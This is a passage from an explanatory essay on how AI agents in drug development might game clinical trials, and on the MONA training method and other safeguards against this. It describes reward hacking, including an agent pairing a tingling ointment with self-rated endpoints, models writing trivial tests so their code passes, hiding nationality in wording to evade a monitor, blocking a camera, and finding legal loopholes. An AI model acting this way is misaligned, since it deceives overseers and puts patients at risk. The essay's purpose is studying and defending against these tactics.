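A better objection is that COMPare didn't test whether the switches made the treatments look better. Some missing secondary outcomes may have appeared in later papers. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review covering eight studies that did test this. Those studies found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials. COMPare is therefore strong evidence that registering outcomes isn't enough to prevent switching, but weaker evidence about how much switching distorts results.

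### Why an AI agent might influence the trial

An AI agent could prepare a misleading success years before there are any data to reinterpret, because the same agent may choose the target, design the molecule and help write the trial protocol. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards,

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the last reward is for trial success, training favours every earlier action that makes success more likely, including actions that merely make the trial easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a general version of this at Google DeepMind. An agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state of its environment and every later reward.

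They are most worried about multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together produce an undeserved reward that none would produce alone. Suppose an agent designs an eczema ointment that makes the skin tingle slightly, and later recommends patients' own itch ratings as the primary endpoint. Patients who feel the tingling guess that they are on the drug and report less itching. A reviewer who saw only one of these choices could easily find it reasonable.

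If such combinations succeed more often, training makes them more common, whether or not the agent intends this. Real trials produce too few results to teach a model to choose them, but a predictor can supply quick rewards for such choices, as it did in the trial-redesign system ClinicalReTrial. A capable model could also work out such a strategy without further training if its instructions named trial success as the goal.

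### Judging steps instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. After each action, an overseer estimates how useful that action will be in the long run. Training then uses only

reward for the action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

and ignores all later rewards. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look good to the overseer. Suppose the agent can recommend either a sound endpoint or one that is easy to influence, with these invented rewards:

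| | Sound endpoint | Easily influenced endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average later reward from the trial | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total under ordinary training (γ = 1) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Total under MONA | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the easily influenced endpoint, but MONA favours the sound one as long as it looks slightly better to the overseer, even if the overseer hasn't discovered how the other could be gamed.

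The researchers tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model decided on loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, but their finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for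 a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

The third test was a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) rechecked the published data, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These results are clear, but the language-model tasks had only two steps and the grid was four squares by four, so the tests were much simpler than a drug programme.

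MONA also reduces performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake. In drug discovery, an overseer who relied on tests in a dish would have rejected the first useful sulfa drug. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

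The loss may be smaller than the Go example suggests. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that he often recognises a good research proposal that he would never have thought of himself, so an agent trained on experts' approval could become better at research than the experts.

Approval is still a proxy, and an agent can learn to exploit it. Filan raised an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that if an overseer approves an action because they wrongly expect a good result, the agent again learns to pursue a bad long-term plan. Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest reward under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. He also agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts that a plan will succeed but doesn't notice that it succeeds in a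 bad way.

AI models that forecast trials could easily be overseers of this kind. A forecaster will give an easily influenced endpoint a high score if it predicts that the endpoint will help the trial succeed. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger with prediction markets. They also found a related problem in the loan task, where hidden references to nationality returned when they based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. An overseer for a drug agent should therefore estimate the benefit to patients and explain how it would come about, rather than predict whether the trial will succeed.

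Heath replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with simple models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained with these overseers never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is little evidence about whether learned overseers are safe, because the agent had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and may not have been capable enough to cheat.

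Human approval can be badly wrong too, as doctors' faith in the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST showed, so developers need trial results to correct their overseers. A sensible compromise would be to train the agent on overseers' approval of its steps, and use other companies' trial results to choose and retrain the overseers. The agent would then gain nothing from influencing its own trial, but it would still depend on overseers who know little about new biology.

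### Safeguards for rewards based on results

A developer who does reward results should keep the rewarded agent away from the trial. An independent team should choose the patients, comparator and endpoint, and analyse the data. In the eczema example, that team could test the ointment against a dummy ointment that also tingles. The team would lose some useful advice, since the agent may know the drug better than anyone. A second agent could help with the design if its reward depended on how precisely the trial measures the drug's effect, whether or not the effect is favourable.

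Registering the endpoint in advance prevents unnoticed changes only if somebody checks the published results against the registration, as COMPare shows. The agent's score should come from the registered outcome at the registered time, not from the headline result of the published paper. If the sponsor never reports that outcome, the agent should get no credit. Legitimate changes should count only if the sponsor declares them before anyone sees results by treatment group. Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours checking each trial, which is very little compared with the work of running one.

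Independent judges should decide whether each patient reached the endpoint, without knowing which treatment the patient received. This matters most for outcomes that need interpretation, such as whether chest pain was a heart attack. Independent judging helps little when patients rate their own outcomes, and it can't fix a badly chosen endpoint.

Penalties for harm are harder to get right. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning in simulated rule systems. In 32 of them, the researchers removed historical amendments that had closed real loopholes. They gave the model the rules and the scoring but did not tell it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the software added a rule against it, so the model had to find another to keep improving its score. It rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes.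 One of these, which US law closed in 2003, had let drug companies repeatedly delay generic competitors.

Training explains only part of that figure. The same model found 54% when the researchers sampled many answers without training it, and its earlier training data may have described these well-documented loopholes. The simulations also covered rules such as patent law, not the conduct of trials. The result on penalties is still relevant, because a bigger penalty has little effect on a strategy that avoids triggering it. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

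A larger penalty for side effects can give an agent more reason to hide them. Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of recording a serious side effect, and the agent can reduce that to 5% by recommending shorter follow-up. This lowers the agent's expected penalty by 0.25 if the penalty is 5, and by 0.5 if it is 10, so doubling the penalty doubles the agent's incentive to recommend shorter follow-up. Before raising the penalty, developers should make harm hard to miss by having independent doctors record side effects and follow patients after the trial ends.

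Agents also need a reason to stop weak projects early, but a bonus for each stop would encourage them to propose drugs just to abandon them. Scoring total benefit minus total cost, over every drug the agent nominates, avoids this. Suppose a drug has already cost 5, its remaining trials would cost 20, and it has a 10% chance of producing a benefit of 100. Then the expected scores are

continue: 0.10 × 100 − 25 = −15

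stop: −5

The agent scores higher by stopping the drug than by continuing, but it would have scored higher still by not nominating it. If it nominates ten such drugs and stops them all, it scores −50. When a drug has a 30% chance of success, continuing would score +5, so the agent has no reason to abandon a promising drug just to protect its record.

Benefit should mean the improvement over the best existing treatment, minus any harm, multiplied by the number of patients who could use the drug. A copy of an existing drug that works no better than the original would earn almost nothing, even if it easily beats a placebo. Scoring by patient benefit is the most valuable of these safeguards because it removes most of the reward for copying and for testing against weak comparators.

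But scoring by benefit also makes the score noisier. In the earlier example, the first agent's drugs have a 60% chance of a benefit of 1, and the second agent's have a 15% chance of a benefit of 10. If each agent completes one project, the second has only a 15% chance of finishing ahead. With ten projects each, its chance rises to about 80%. A developer who compares the agents after one or two results will therefore usually prefer the first, more cautious agent, even when scoring by benefit.
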